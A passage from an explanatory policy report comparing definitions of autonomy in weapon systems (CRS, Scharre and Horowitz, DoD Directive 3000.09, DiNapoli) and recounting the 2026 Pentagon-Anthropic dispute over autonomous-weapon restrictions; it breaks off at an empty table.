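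Commanders have good reason to judge how a weapon is used, but a legislature also has a practical reason to look at the device itself. New orders or software could move the Korean towers from one end of their range of autonomy to the other overnight, and nobody outside the army would see the change. Congress can inspect the weapons it buys more easily than the settings in a command post. The highest degree of autonomy a weapon allows therefore matters when Congress decides whether to buy it, even if the weapon never operates that way in peacetime.

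### Did a human pick the target?

CRS argues that many writers use a test for lethal autonomy that is both too broad and too narrow. They ask only whether a human made the targeting decision, and if one did, they do not count the weapon as autonomous.

CRS argues that a definition of autonomous weapons is too broad if it includes every weapon for which no person has designated the individuals to be killed. Its hypothetical example is a cruise missile fired at a terrorist base identified in earlier intelligence reports. People come and go before the launch and during the flight, so nobody has chosen the individuals who are inside when the missile arrives. The missile would therefore count as autonomous under this definition, although few people would call it that. An ordinary unguided bomb would often count as autonomous for the same reason.

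To show that the test is too narrow, CRS replaces the missile with a robot with a gun. Someone sends it to a particular place to kill everybody there. A human has picked the target just as much as with the missile, so by this test the robot is not autonomous. Yet CRS thinks many writers would see it as the kind of autonomous killing that worries them.

The test puts the cruise missile and the robot in the same class, however "target" is defined. Both pass if a place can be the target, since a human picked the base, and both fail if the target has to be a person. The test therefore can't explain why the two weapons seem so different. Execution flexibility can explain it, because the missile flies to a point and explodes, while the robot moves around, looks for people, chooses whom to shoot first and judges when it has finished.

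CRS's third example is an air-to-air missile fired at a group of hostile aircraft. The missile selects one of them, and most people treat that choice as part of the pilot's original decision to attack the group. CRS then supposes that there are also airliners in the area, and that the missile's software evaluates and rejects them. CRS compares this case with a robot soldier that enters a village with orders to kill enemy soldiers and avoid harming civilians. It asks whether the two cases differ meaningfully, apart from the presumption that the missile is more reliable at telling friend from foe.

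*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes how pilots use missiles that find their target only after launch. The pilot may never see the enemy aircraft, even in an image, and relies on radar data, identification signals and knowledge of the wider situation. The missile flies to a point in the sky and switches on its seeker. Pilots follow procedures to ensure that only the intended aircraft will be in the seeker's view. A pilot who fired when airliners would be in that view would give up much of the control that makes the missile acceptable.

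The missile and the village robot also differ on CRS's two factors. The missile searches one patch of sky for a short time, and it can do little except steer and explode. The robot has to pick soldiers out of a population, which in practice is a much looser target description, and it can enter houses, wait or pursue. Still, some accepted weapons already leave part of the sorting to software, so a rule against all machine sorting would forbid them too.

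### Five weapons on the two axes

CRS discusses enough weapons to show how the factors combine. It doesn't score them, so the grades below are based on its descriptions. The Harpy's grade for flexibility is an inference from how it searches.

| Weapon | Target specificity | Execution flexibility | How CRS says people regard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a ship's defence against missiles | High: incoming objects that meet strict criteria, close to the ship | Low: it shoots down what meets the criteria | Many treat it as an exception or a forerunner; some call it "automated" |
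| Air-to-air missile that chooses one aircraft from a formation | Very high: the pilot designates the formation at launch | Moderate: it chooses among those aircraft and steers itself | Raises few concerns, if any |
| Encapsulated torpedo, a sea mine that releases a torpedo at a hostile ship | Medium: the area is fixed, but the moment is open and civilian ships may pass | Moderate: the torpedo pursues the ship | Could cause some controversy |
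| Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and attacks radars | Low: any hostile radar it detects in the area | Moderate: it searches and strikes by itself | Plausibly autonomous by most definitions |
| Robot sent to hunt down one particular person | Very high: a single individual within a region | High: it may pursue the person in many ways | Raises the same concerns as a robot soldier |

Phalanx and the hunting robot show why CRS needs two factors. People have defined the target narrowly for both, but Phalanx has hardly any choice of action, while the robot has a great deal. CRS finds that people react to them very differently.

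CRS uses this pattern to explain why most regulations and critics make an exception for defensive weapons such as Phalanx. Writers often say that autonomous warfare begins when humans no longer control targeting, and no sailor selects the individual missile that Phalanx shoots down. CRS suggests that the exception exists because the targets are tightly defined and the weapon can do only one thing. Human Rights Watch, for example, calls these defences "automated", so its objection to autonomous weapons does not extend to them.

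Not everyone agrees about the missiles. CRS cites the researcher Nicholas Marsh, who argued that missiles already in service, including the British Brimstone, show "full autonomy" under many definitions that supporters of a ban have proposed. Such definitions are a problem for supporters who want to ban only future weapons.

CRS calls its scheme a continuum, but the scheme rates weapons on two independent factors, so it can't place them all in a single order. A landmine has almost no execution flexibility but will explode under anyone, while the hunting robot has a single target and many ways to reach it. CRS gives no rule for deciding which is more autonomous, just as Marra and McNeil gave none for combining their three measures. The scheme reliably ranks two weapons only when one has less narrowly specified targets than the other and at least as much execution flexibility.

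### Independence that people grant

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Ground Forces Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2018) defines autonomy more generally, as "the level of independence that humans grant a system to execute a given task".

The word *level* makes autonomy a matter of degree, and the phrase *that humans grant* makes it a permission. On this reading, a highly capable drone has no autonomy in firing if its commander has not allowed it to fire, while a crude drone can have a lot if its commander permits it. The US Air Force laboratory's scale mainly graded drones on capability, so it could rank these two in the opposite order. The phrase *to execute a given task* ties the permission to one task, so the same drone may have different levels of autonomy for different tasks.

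CRS describes autonomy as the condition or quality of being self-governing in an assigned task. The system must rely on its own situational awareness, planning and decision-making. CRS explains situational awareness as integrated sensing, perceiving and analysing. Sensing corresponds to observing in the OODA loop; perceiving and analysing to orienting; planning and decision-making to deciding; and carrying out the task to acting.

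This second sentence concerns ability, so it doesn't fit easily with the first. A landmine that soldiers have buried and left is highly autonomous by the first sentence but not at all by the second, because it has no situational awareness. A drone that could conduct a whole search by itself but follows a pilot's every command has the ability to govern itself but not the permission. The definition works best for machines that have both.

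The third sentence places autonomy on "a spectrum of automation", where people can adjust independent decision-making to suit the mission, the level of risk and the degree of teamwork between humans and machines. This supports the 2016 report's idea of a range, because it treats independence as adjustable. It also makes autonomy a part of automation, though some engineers would treat the two as different in kind. The sentence doesn't specify how much independence suits a given risk. A commander could use it to justify tighter control over a crowded town or looser control over an empty sea, but would need to find the standard for either choice elsewhere.

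### Where the wording came from

CRS states in a footnote that it took this definition directly from the *Joint Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, issued in October 2016 by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers. The document described how American forces might use robots in the future and did not set rules for weapons.

Colonel Hank Lutz, who led the Joint Staff's robotics team, had outlined it seven months earlier in *Robotic and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and the Joint Force* (Lutz, 2016). The central idea was that by 2035 American forces would use mixed teams of humans and robotic systems, in many combinations, to give commanders more options. That purpose explains why the definition mentions teamwork. A planner who wants to combine soldiers with supply trucks, scouts and armed vehicles needs a word for an adjustable share of the work more than a boundary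 between two legal classes of weapon.

The Australian Defence Force's *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2021) also cites the document. It extends the subject to software that a human has authorised to act for them, without a physical robot, so permission again matters more than machinery.

The 2018 report dates the *Joint Concept* to 16 October 2016, probably by mistake, since the Australian document and a later Congressional Research Service (CRS) report both give 19 October. The later report, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), also quotes the document's definition of autonomy, but from an appendix and without the sentences about independence and a spectrum, so its readers learn only that an autonomous system is self-governing. The two CRS reports therefore used the same military document to give Congress different impressions of autonomy, as an adjustable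 permission in 2018 and as an ability in 2020.

### An autonomous weapon under an "automated" heading

The 2018 report also reproduces the Pentagon's definition of an *autonomous* weapon system under the odd heading "Automated Weapon System", although the definition refers to "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems". The abbreviation AWS fits both terms, which may explain the heading. In 2020, CRS put the same definition under "Autonomous Weapon System".

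The label matters because some writers, including Human Rights Watch, use "automated" and "autonomous" for different kinds of weapons. The Pentagon's definition would cover any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it follows a short list of rules or learns. But in CRS's 2020 report, an automated system is typically one whose responses people have fixed in advance. A reader who combined that description with the 2018 heading might wrongly conclude that the Pentagon's definition covers only simple machines that follow rules.

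### Three categories based on the operator

In the primer of March 2026, CRS sets out the Pentagon's classes of weapon and gives each its popular name:

| Category | What the operator does | Popular name |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual targets or specific target groups that the weapon engages | Human in the loop |
| Human-supervised autonomous | Watches the weapon and can halt an engagement | Human on the loop |
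| Lethal autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and engages targets without further intervention | Human out of the loop |

CRS explains that these definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, rather than on how sophisticated the weapon is. A missile with an excellent seeker is semi-autonomous if a person chose the ship it will strike, while a much cruder weapon is autonomous if it finds its own target.

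The primer's opening is harder to reconcile with that principle. In it, CRS describes lethal autonomous weapons as a special class that uses sensors and computer algorithms to identify targets independently, and adds that they are not yet in widespread development. The definition that follows requires no particular algorithm, and in 2016 CRS thought the Harpy already met most definitions, but a reader of the opening could easily picture something very advanced.

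The primer also contrasts supervised weapons with lethal autonomous ones. But under the Pentagon's definition, as CRS copied it in 2018, supervised weapons are a type of autonomous weapon. A weapon that would fire without the gunner's approval is therefore autonomous even if she has a stop button. A reader who relied only on the primer's three names might think that a weapon with a stop button is not autonomous.

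Even an out-of-the-loop weapon depends on a slower human loop, like that of the officer at the bridge. In a separate paper, the Congressional Research Service (March 2026) explains that a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon before it can operate autonomously.

### Whether the categories cut the continuum

One way to reconcile the 2016 and 2026 accounts is to treat the categories as divisions of the continuum, just as the law sets a voting age although age is continuous. On this reading, the Pentagon chose the points at which a weapon's degree of autonomy changes its legal class.

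This works fairly well for the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Suppose the officer's rule allows an attack on any launcher along four kilometres of road until dusk. He then narrows it to one bend in the road, and finally to the next ten seconds, when the gunner can see a single vehicle there. He has gone from describing a class of target to, in effect, pointing at one vehicle. No single step seems decisive, so the boundary marked by the Pentagon's phrase "specific target groups" has to be chosen. Four aircraft in formation would clearly qualify as a specific group, while every tank in a province would not.

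The Pentagon's line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons does not exactly match CRS's idea of specificity. CRS treats Phalanx as having high target specificity because strict criteria define what it may shoot. The Pentagon counts a weapon as semi-autonomous only if a person has selected the target itself or its group. Phalanx's criteria do not meet that requirement, because nobody selects the particular missile.

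CRS measures its two factors when people set the weapon in motion, but a supervisor with a stop button acts afterwards. Two guns can have the same targets and the same freedom of action even if only one has a supervisor. The boundary between "on" and "out of" the loop therefore depends on a third factor, supervision, and does not mark a point on the 2016 continuum. People could also grade supervision, for instance by how many seconds the supervisor has to stop the gun and how much she can see.

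The accounts diverge most clearly when they deal with the same weapon:

| Weapon | 2016 continuum | 2018 definition | 2026 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's defensive gun that fires by itself while a sailor can stop it | Fairly low | Much independence in one narrow task | Human-supervised autonomous |
| Border gun that could fire by itself but now needs consent | Low as used; higher at the top of its range | Little independence granted for firing | Depends on whether "can" refers to its design or its present setting |
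| Robot hunting one person whom a commander has named | High because of its flexibility | Much independence in the pursuit, none in choosing the person | Semi-autonomous if it engages only that person |

In the first and last rows, the order reverses: the hunting robot is more autonomous than the ship's gun on CRS's continuum but less autonomous in the Pentagon's classes. Dividing a single continuum into classes could not reverse the order. The Pentagon's classes are compatible with autonomy being a matter of degree, but they leave out one of CRS's two factors and add supervision.

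The accounts reasonably differ because they address different questions. The commander's naming of one person matters most if Congress wants to know whether a human chose who would die, but it offers little reassurance about how unpredictable the robot might be on the way to that person. The label "semi-autonomous" would not fully describe the dangers of a robot that could break into houses and use force against anyone who blocked its path.

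### Three spectrums at once

Scharre and Horowitz explain why the word "autonomy" covers so many ideas. In its simplest form, they write, autonomy is a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. They share the Defense Science Board's doubts about levels of autonomy. They argue that autonomy varies along three independent dimensions, so a machine lies on "three spectrums simultaneously".

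The first dimension is the *command-and-control relationship between human and machine*. It covers whether the human is in, on or out of the loop, which does not depend on the machine's intelligence.

The second is the *complexity of the machine*. People often call a simple mechanical response, such as that of a toaster or a tripwire, "automatic", and a more complex rule-based system, such as a programmable thermostat, "automated". Some reserve "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody could predict directly from their code, such as a robot that teaches itself to walk. Like Marra and McNeil, Scharre and Horowitz find no clear boundaries between these terms.

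The third is the *type of decision being automated*. A toaster and a mine match on the first two dimensions, since both work by a simple switch and neither needs a human once activated, but the mine can kill people. For this reason, Scharre and Horowitz consider it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A self-driving car, for example, may steer itself while a person chooses the destination.

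Their scheme helps explain the 2026 categories. The Pentagon fixes the third dimension, the type of task, by considering only how weapons select and engage targets. It then grades the first dimension and ignores the second, complexity. CRS had noted in its 2020 report that the Pentagon classifies weapons by the function they perform without human intervention, not by their complexity. The 2018 definition covers all kinds of tasks, so it leaves the third dimension open. Execution flexibility, from 2016, spans the second and third dimensions, because a system that may do more by itself usually needs more complex machinery and takes over more tasks.

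Scharre and Horowitz still want a dividing line for weapons. They define an autonomous weapon system as one "intended to select and engage targets where a human has not decided" on those specific targets. They use "decision" only for what people do, to avoid arguments about whether machines have free will. They suggest "self-targeted" and "human-targeted" weapons as clearer terms than the usual ones. A human-targeted missile would still be human-targeted if it gained a better seeker or the ability to dodge threats.

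They also had a practical motive. In 2015 they held that autonomous weapons, with rare exceptions, did not yet exist, and that a definition covering many existing weapons was therefore almost certainly wrong. If a missile with a homing seeker counted as selecting its target, they wrote, autonomous weapons would have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and the debate would be a fuss about nothing. This is a fair warning against careless wording, but it partly assumes its conclusion. Someone who believes that armed forces accepted homing missiles too easily could use the same history to argue for more scrutiny of them.

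CRS classifies the encapsulated torpedo differently from Scharre and Horowitz because they disagree over whether a fixed location is enough to keep a human in charge of choosing the target. Scharre and Horowitz count it as a weapon that selects its own target because nobody has chosen the ship it will pursue, and they compare it to munitions that search an area. They name the PMK-2, then in Russian and Chinese service, as one of the few existing autonomous weapons. CRS cites their paper for this type of weapon but discusses it among weapons with closely specified targets, while noting that the delay and the possible presence of civilian ships make its targeting less specific.

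CRS also treats geography differently from Scharre and Horowitz. For CRS, a wider search area lowers target specificity and so increases autonomy. For Scharre and Horowitz, a border gun and a robot that roams a region can both be fully autonomous, but the robot is riskier. They say risk also depends on factors such as whether a weapon attacks people or objects, how destructive it is and how many civilians are likely to be nearby. Their approach keeps "autonomous" to a single meaning, while CRS's has the advantage that any description of a weapon's autonomy must also state the area and the time.

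Horowitz has since put more emphasis on degree. He and Lauren Kahn argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that lawmakers need to understand how autonomous a weapon is, rather than whether it is autonomous. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, but would update the Pentagon's existing definitions instead of replacing them.

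## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

The definitions Tan would update come from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the original the first policy of its kind in the world. His Pentagon office wrote the revision, so he knows the text well and has a stake in defending it.

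The Pentagon's 2012 directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. It sorts weapons by what the operator does, sets standards for testing and training, and requires senior officials to give extra approval for some weapons. Horowitz writes that people misread the directive in opposite ways. Campaigners outside the Pentagon thought the department was stockpiling killer robots, while many officials inside thought the directive prohibited them.

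### What the definitions test

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets by itself, even when an operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*).

The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what people intend them to do. The difference matters for any weapon with two settings, because it can do things that its operator does not currently intend.

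Set beside the OODA loop, the definitions deal almost entirely with the last two stages:

| Stage | What the definitions ask | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Nothing | Whether a person or a sensor found the target, and what the sensor missed |
| Orient | Nothing directly | Who identified the object, and whether the operator saw more than a label |
| Decide | Whether an operator selected the target or its group | How long she had and how much she knew |
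| Act | Whether the weapon can engage by itself, and whether an operator can halt it | How long it flies, how far it searches and how much it destroys |

DiNapoli, a lawyer in the US Army, describes machines that worked on the first three stages of the loop at Project Convergence 2020, a demonstration of new military technology. A ground station called TITAN combined data from various sources. Software called Prometheus recognised threats in the data and produced coordinates, and another program, FIRESTORM, matched targets with weapons. The directive governs none of the three because they are not weapon systems.

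The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, and mines. The American policy on autonomous weapons therefore does not cover landmines, which strike people nobody has chosen.

Some of the gaps in the definitions matter less because of other requirements in the directive. The display must be "readily understandable to trained operators", which affects orientation. Tests must also show that a weapon completes its engagements within the time and area that commanders intend, and that it otherwise breaks off or prompts an operator for further input. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) counts such limits toward a weapon's degree of autonomy in its continuum, but here it reports them as conditions of safe design, which do not affect the weapon's category. A missile that may search for ten hours is therefore no more autonomous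 under the directive than one that may search for ten minutes, although it needs much more evidence that it will stay within its limits.

### Two approvals, and the ways around them

Some weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both stages. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must also approve fielding. A working group that includes the Pentagon's top lawyer and its director of operational testing advises these officials.

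Horowitz stresses that the directive does not limit research, experiments or prototypes, which come before the first approval. An engineer may build a working autonomous weapon before any of these officials has considered it.

Horowitz lists two exemptions from the senior review, one for autonomous systems that protect bases and ships and one for non-lethal systems. He argues that the ordinary reviews are enough for both. The first exemption depends on a weapon's purpose. The Phalanx gun, for example, meets the definition of an autonomous weapon but is exempt from the senior review because it only defends. CRS writes that the review also covers some semi-autonomous systems. Horowitz mentions only autonomous ones, and he compares semi-autonomous weapons with today's precision-guided munitions.

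The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in a case of "urgent military need". According to CRS, every covered weapon must still pass testing. A weapon must be tested again if its software later changes how it operates, for example because the system has learned from new data. The waiver still removes an important check, and commanders are most likely to claim an urgent need during a war, when they have had little time to learn how a new weapon behaves.

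### One missile fired in two ways

Suppose a warship carries a missile whose seeker recognises ships by their shape. A patrol aircraft finds an enemy frigate, and the operator marks that frigate and fires. The missile flies a hundred kilometres, finds the ship again and hits it. Nobody intervenes after launch, but the weapon is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. CRS classifies such "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous.

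The next day the enemy jams the link to the aircraft. The operator now enters a class of frigate and a square of sea thirty kilometres across, and the missile searches the square and strikes the first ship that matches. The weapon has become autonomous, although its engine, warhead and seeker are the same. The operator still decides what kind of ship to attack, but the missile now observes, identifies and selects the particular ship.

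Several launches fall between these two:

| What the operator specifies | Likely category | Possible dispute |
|---|---|---|
| One frigate on the screen | Semi-autonomous | Little |
| Four frigates sailing together, any of which the missile may hit | Semi-autonomous | Little, because they form a specific group |
| A class of frigate, in a small area where an aircraft saw one five minutes ago | Uncertain | Has the operator selected that ship, or only described it? |
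| A class of frigate, in a wide area where nobody has seen one | Autonomous | How much the change of category should matter |

The third row is difficult because the phrase "specific target groups" sets no limit on the size of a group or the age of the information about it. If the aircraft's report is five minutes old, the frigate can't have gone far, and the operator can reasonably say she chose it. If the report is six hours old, a different frigate may be there.

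Because the missile has both settings, its category, like that of the Korean border guns, depends on whether officials go by its design or by its setting at launch. Design is the better basis for the senior review, because officials have to decide before the missile enters service and can't know which setting a captain will use. The setting is much more informative for judging a particular attack.

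Horowitz would dispute how much the answer matters. He imagines an air-to-air missile that uses artificial intelligence to find its target where no communications are possible, and that nobody can overrule after launch. A commander has authorised force and an operator has fired, just as with the existing AIM-120 missile. The difference, he writes, is that the seeker is "now smarter". The chain of responsibility is the same, but a smarter seeker also makes it practical to fire at a ship that nobody has located. Ten years earlier, he and Paul Scharre had distinguished autonomous weapons from others by whether a human had decided on the specific targets, a test that would make the second launch autonomous.

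The exemption for protecting bases and ships does not cover an anti-ship missile used to attack, so under this classification the missile's search mode would ordinarily need both senior approvals. This gives a programme office that is short of time a motive to describe an area of sea as a specific target group.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive allows both launches if they meet its general standard, which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The document does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", and Horowitz writes that his office left it out on purpose.

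CRS explains that judgment here means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. This includes a person determining that the use will comply with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. A person can do all of this before launch, as the officer at the bridge did when he wrote his rule. The standard therefore concerns his slow loop rather than the fast one that "in the loop" usually refers to.

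A US government paper from August 2018 described "appropriate" as a flexible term. The right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

Horowitz illustrates this with the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed planes that fly alongside a piloted fighter. The current design leaves the use of force to the pilot. He imagines a later version that a commander sends into a war zone with authority to find and attack enemy bombers by itself. The commander would be responsible for those attacks. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to justify when the battlefield is "cleaner". An autonomous tank is a harder case because it could meet a much greater variety of targets and situations, so he expects it to have more human oversight and a narrower mission.

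The best argument for this standard is that the stricter one would condemn weapons that almost everyone accepts. Nobody can call back an unguided bomb, and many guided missiles are beyond their operator's control after launch. Horowitz also expects a war in the western Pacific to be fought without reliable communications. A missile that needed human permission would often be useless there, while a rule requiring human judgment before launch would still leave a person accountable for the attack.

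Critics reasonably reply that an operator's sound judgment can become wrong while the missile is in the air. If the enemy frigate surrenders during that time, it is no longer a lawful target, but it has the same shape as before. Limiting the search to ten minutes would reduce this danger, but the phrase "appropriate levels" does not specify a limit.

The word "appropriate" also sets no minimum that an outsider could check, and the department that wants the weapon decides how much judgment is enough. The United States has a firmer rule for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. Horowitz defends this exception because nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive. The exception weakens any claim that "in the loop" is too vague to use, although a president's decision is easier to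 identify than the many decisions in a battle.

### DiNapoli's alternative

DiNapoli agrees with Horowitz that the Pentagon should stop talking about the loop, but he wants it to use the phrase "meaningful human control" instead. Horowitz reports that campaigners for a ban use this phrase and that American officials have consistently opposed it because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. DiNapoli thinks the officials have sometimes read "control" too narrowly, as if it meant operating the weapon by hand.

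His first argument against the loop is that it is hard to say where a loop begins and ends. In a car with adaptive cruise control, the computer keeps a set distance from the car in front. The driver is in the loop if the process includes steering, but on the loop, watching, if it includes only speed and distance. Neither description is wrong, even though she does the same thing in both cases.

DiNapoli's stronger objection is that being in the loop requires only that a person be present. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is in the loop, and so is someone who understands the picture and can reject it.

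He adds that focusing on the operator draws attention away from the designers. In August 2017, the crew of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* became confused after control of the steering moved by accident to another station on the bridge. The ship collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The people who designed and installed the system faced no known consequences.

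DiNapoli defines control as generally meaningful "if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". He compares this with four earlier proposals. Three, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the campaign group Article 36 and the Red Cross, require some ability to intervene. The fourth, from the Center for a New American Security, instead requires informed decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. Like the fourth proposal, DiNapoli's definition does not require the ability to intervene, partly because states already use weapons that do not allow it.

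People can exercise his kind of control by designing and testing the system, taking part in its operation, or supervising it. If they do less of one, they need to do more of the others. He compares this to a father walking in a park with his own daughter and a neighbour's child. The father has taught his daughter to stop at the road, so he can rely on a word to stop her, but he may have to take the other child's hand.

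Applying this test to the missile that searches a square of sea means asking whether the designers found out which ships the seeker confuses, and whether the operator knows. The directive's central standard does not state these questions. If nobody can explain why the seeker selects some hulls over others, and testing has not shown how it behaves, DiNapoli would call the control an illusion. The directive already covers some of this by requiring realistic tests and trained operators. His main addition is to apply the same test to software that develops and nominates targets, where he finds almost no public policy.

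DiNapoli's definition is less useful as a limit, because he does not say how much testing makes up for how little supervision. He first uses C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, as an example of a weapon whose operator may have too little time to do more than press a button. He then uses it to show that control can remain meaningful with no operator involved, because engineers built their judgment into the program. Both descriptions may be accurate, but together they would let an army answer a complaint about a hurried operator by citing the weapon's testing. The Red Cross doubts whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when a weapon selects and attacks targets. It probably can for a gun that shoots at falling shells. It is harder for the bridge software, because someone who tested it last year could not have known that friendly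 engineers would arrive at four o'clock.

### The revision of 2026 and the duty to tell Congress

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews of the directive. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the update was to account for AI's fast-changing capabilities.

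The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new version seems to have become public by late November 2026, so the January 2023 text is the latest known. The Pentagon could have changed the directive without announcing it.

The Pentagon had already revised its doctrine on targeting in April 2026. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes the revision, which the Pentagon did not publish. It anticipates a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The directive does not require this, and Horowitz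 had complained a year earlier that senior officials kept saying it did.

Because the directive is the Pentagon's own policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Congress has instead required officials to report what they do:

- **Section 251 of the defence act for 2024** requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, with a description and the reasons.
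- **Section 1066 of the act for 2025** requires a comprehensive report every year, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- **Section 1061 of the act for 2026** requires notice to Congress of any waiver under the directive.

Under these duties, members learn about a decision but get no veto over it. The duties also depend on the Pentagon's definitions, so if officials class the searching missile as semi-autonomous, it may never appear in the annual report.

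In *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Congressional Research Service (CRS) noted in April that Congress had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability. Members had introduced related bills, including S. 4113 in the current Congress. CRS suggested that Congress could write the directive's requirements into law, ask for more notifications, or deny funding for particular uses.

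### "Fully autonomous weapons" in a contract

Those suggestions followed a quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's court petition dates the central disagreement to that September, when the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

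The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful military uses to allow. Since American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, "all lawful uses" could include them. CRS reports that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other leading AI model, in such weapons, so the two sides were arguing about a possible future use.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous ones. The company did not ask for a permanent ban. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Amodei also accepted that the military makes operational decisions, and said the exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

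CRS treats "full autonomy" as another name for a human out of the loop. The phrase clearly applies when Claude, on board the missile, chooses a ship in the square of sea, but not when Claude ranks ships for an analyst and an operator chooses one, although Claude may have done most of the orienting. Suppose Claude selects the ship and orders the launch, and an officer has one minute to cancel. The directive would count this operator-supervised weapon as autonomous, but a lawyer could argue that the officer's veto keeps it from being *fully* autonomous. A contract that used "full autonomy" without defining it would not settle whether it covered this weapon.

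The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide when the technology is ready, so a better definition would not have ended the dispute. The Pentagon could say that the exception was unnecessary, because a model as unreliable as Amodei described should fail the directive's tests. Anthropic could answer that the Pentagon decides whether a system passes those tests and can rewrite the directive.

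On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then moved to label the company a supply chain risk and sent formal notices under two statutes on 4 March. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., on 9 March, and the two courts reached different results.

In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic in the case about one statute. She found that the government had acted to make a public example of the company for criticising it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the company's designation as a supply chain risk under the other statute. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their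 work for the department. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised under the contract. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but held that the statute depends on Anthropic's actions, not its motives. They did not decide what counts as a fully autonomous weapon. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a reprint of an ABC News report, quotes her view that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

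Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. The government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

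## Air defences that fire faster than people can decide

Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about a possible future weapon, but weapons that meet the directive's definition of "autonomous" have guarded ships and bases for decades, because some missiles arrive before a person can approve a shot at them. Armies and navies have investigated several of the worst mistakes made with these weapons in detail, so there is evidence of how well people supervise them.

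### One switch, two places on the spectrum

With Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, people can keep the decision to fire or let the weapon fire by itself under conditions they have set. Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, and is a ship's last defence against missiles. Aegis links the radar, computers and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers. Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. According to CSIS's *Patriot*, a typical battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and 18 countries operate the system.

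| Stage | Phalanx | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
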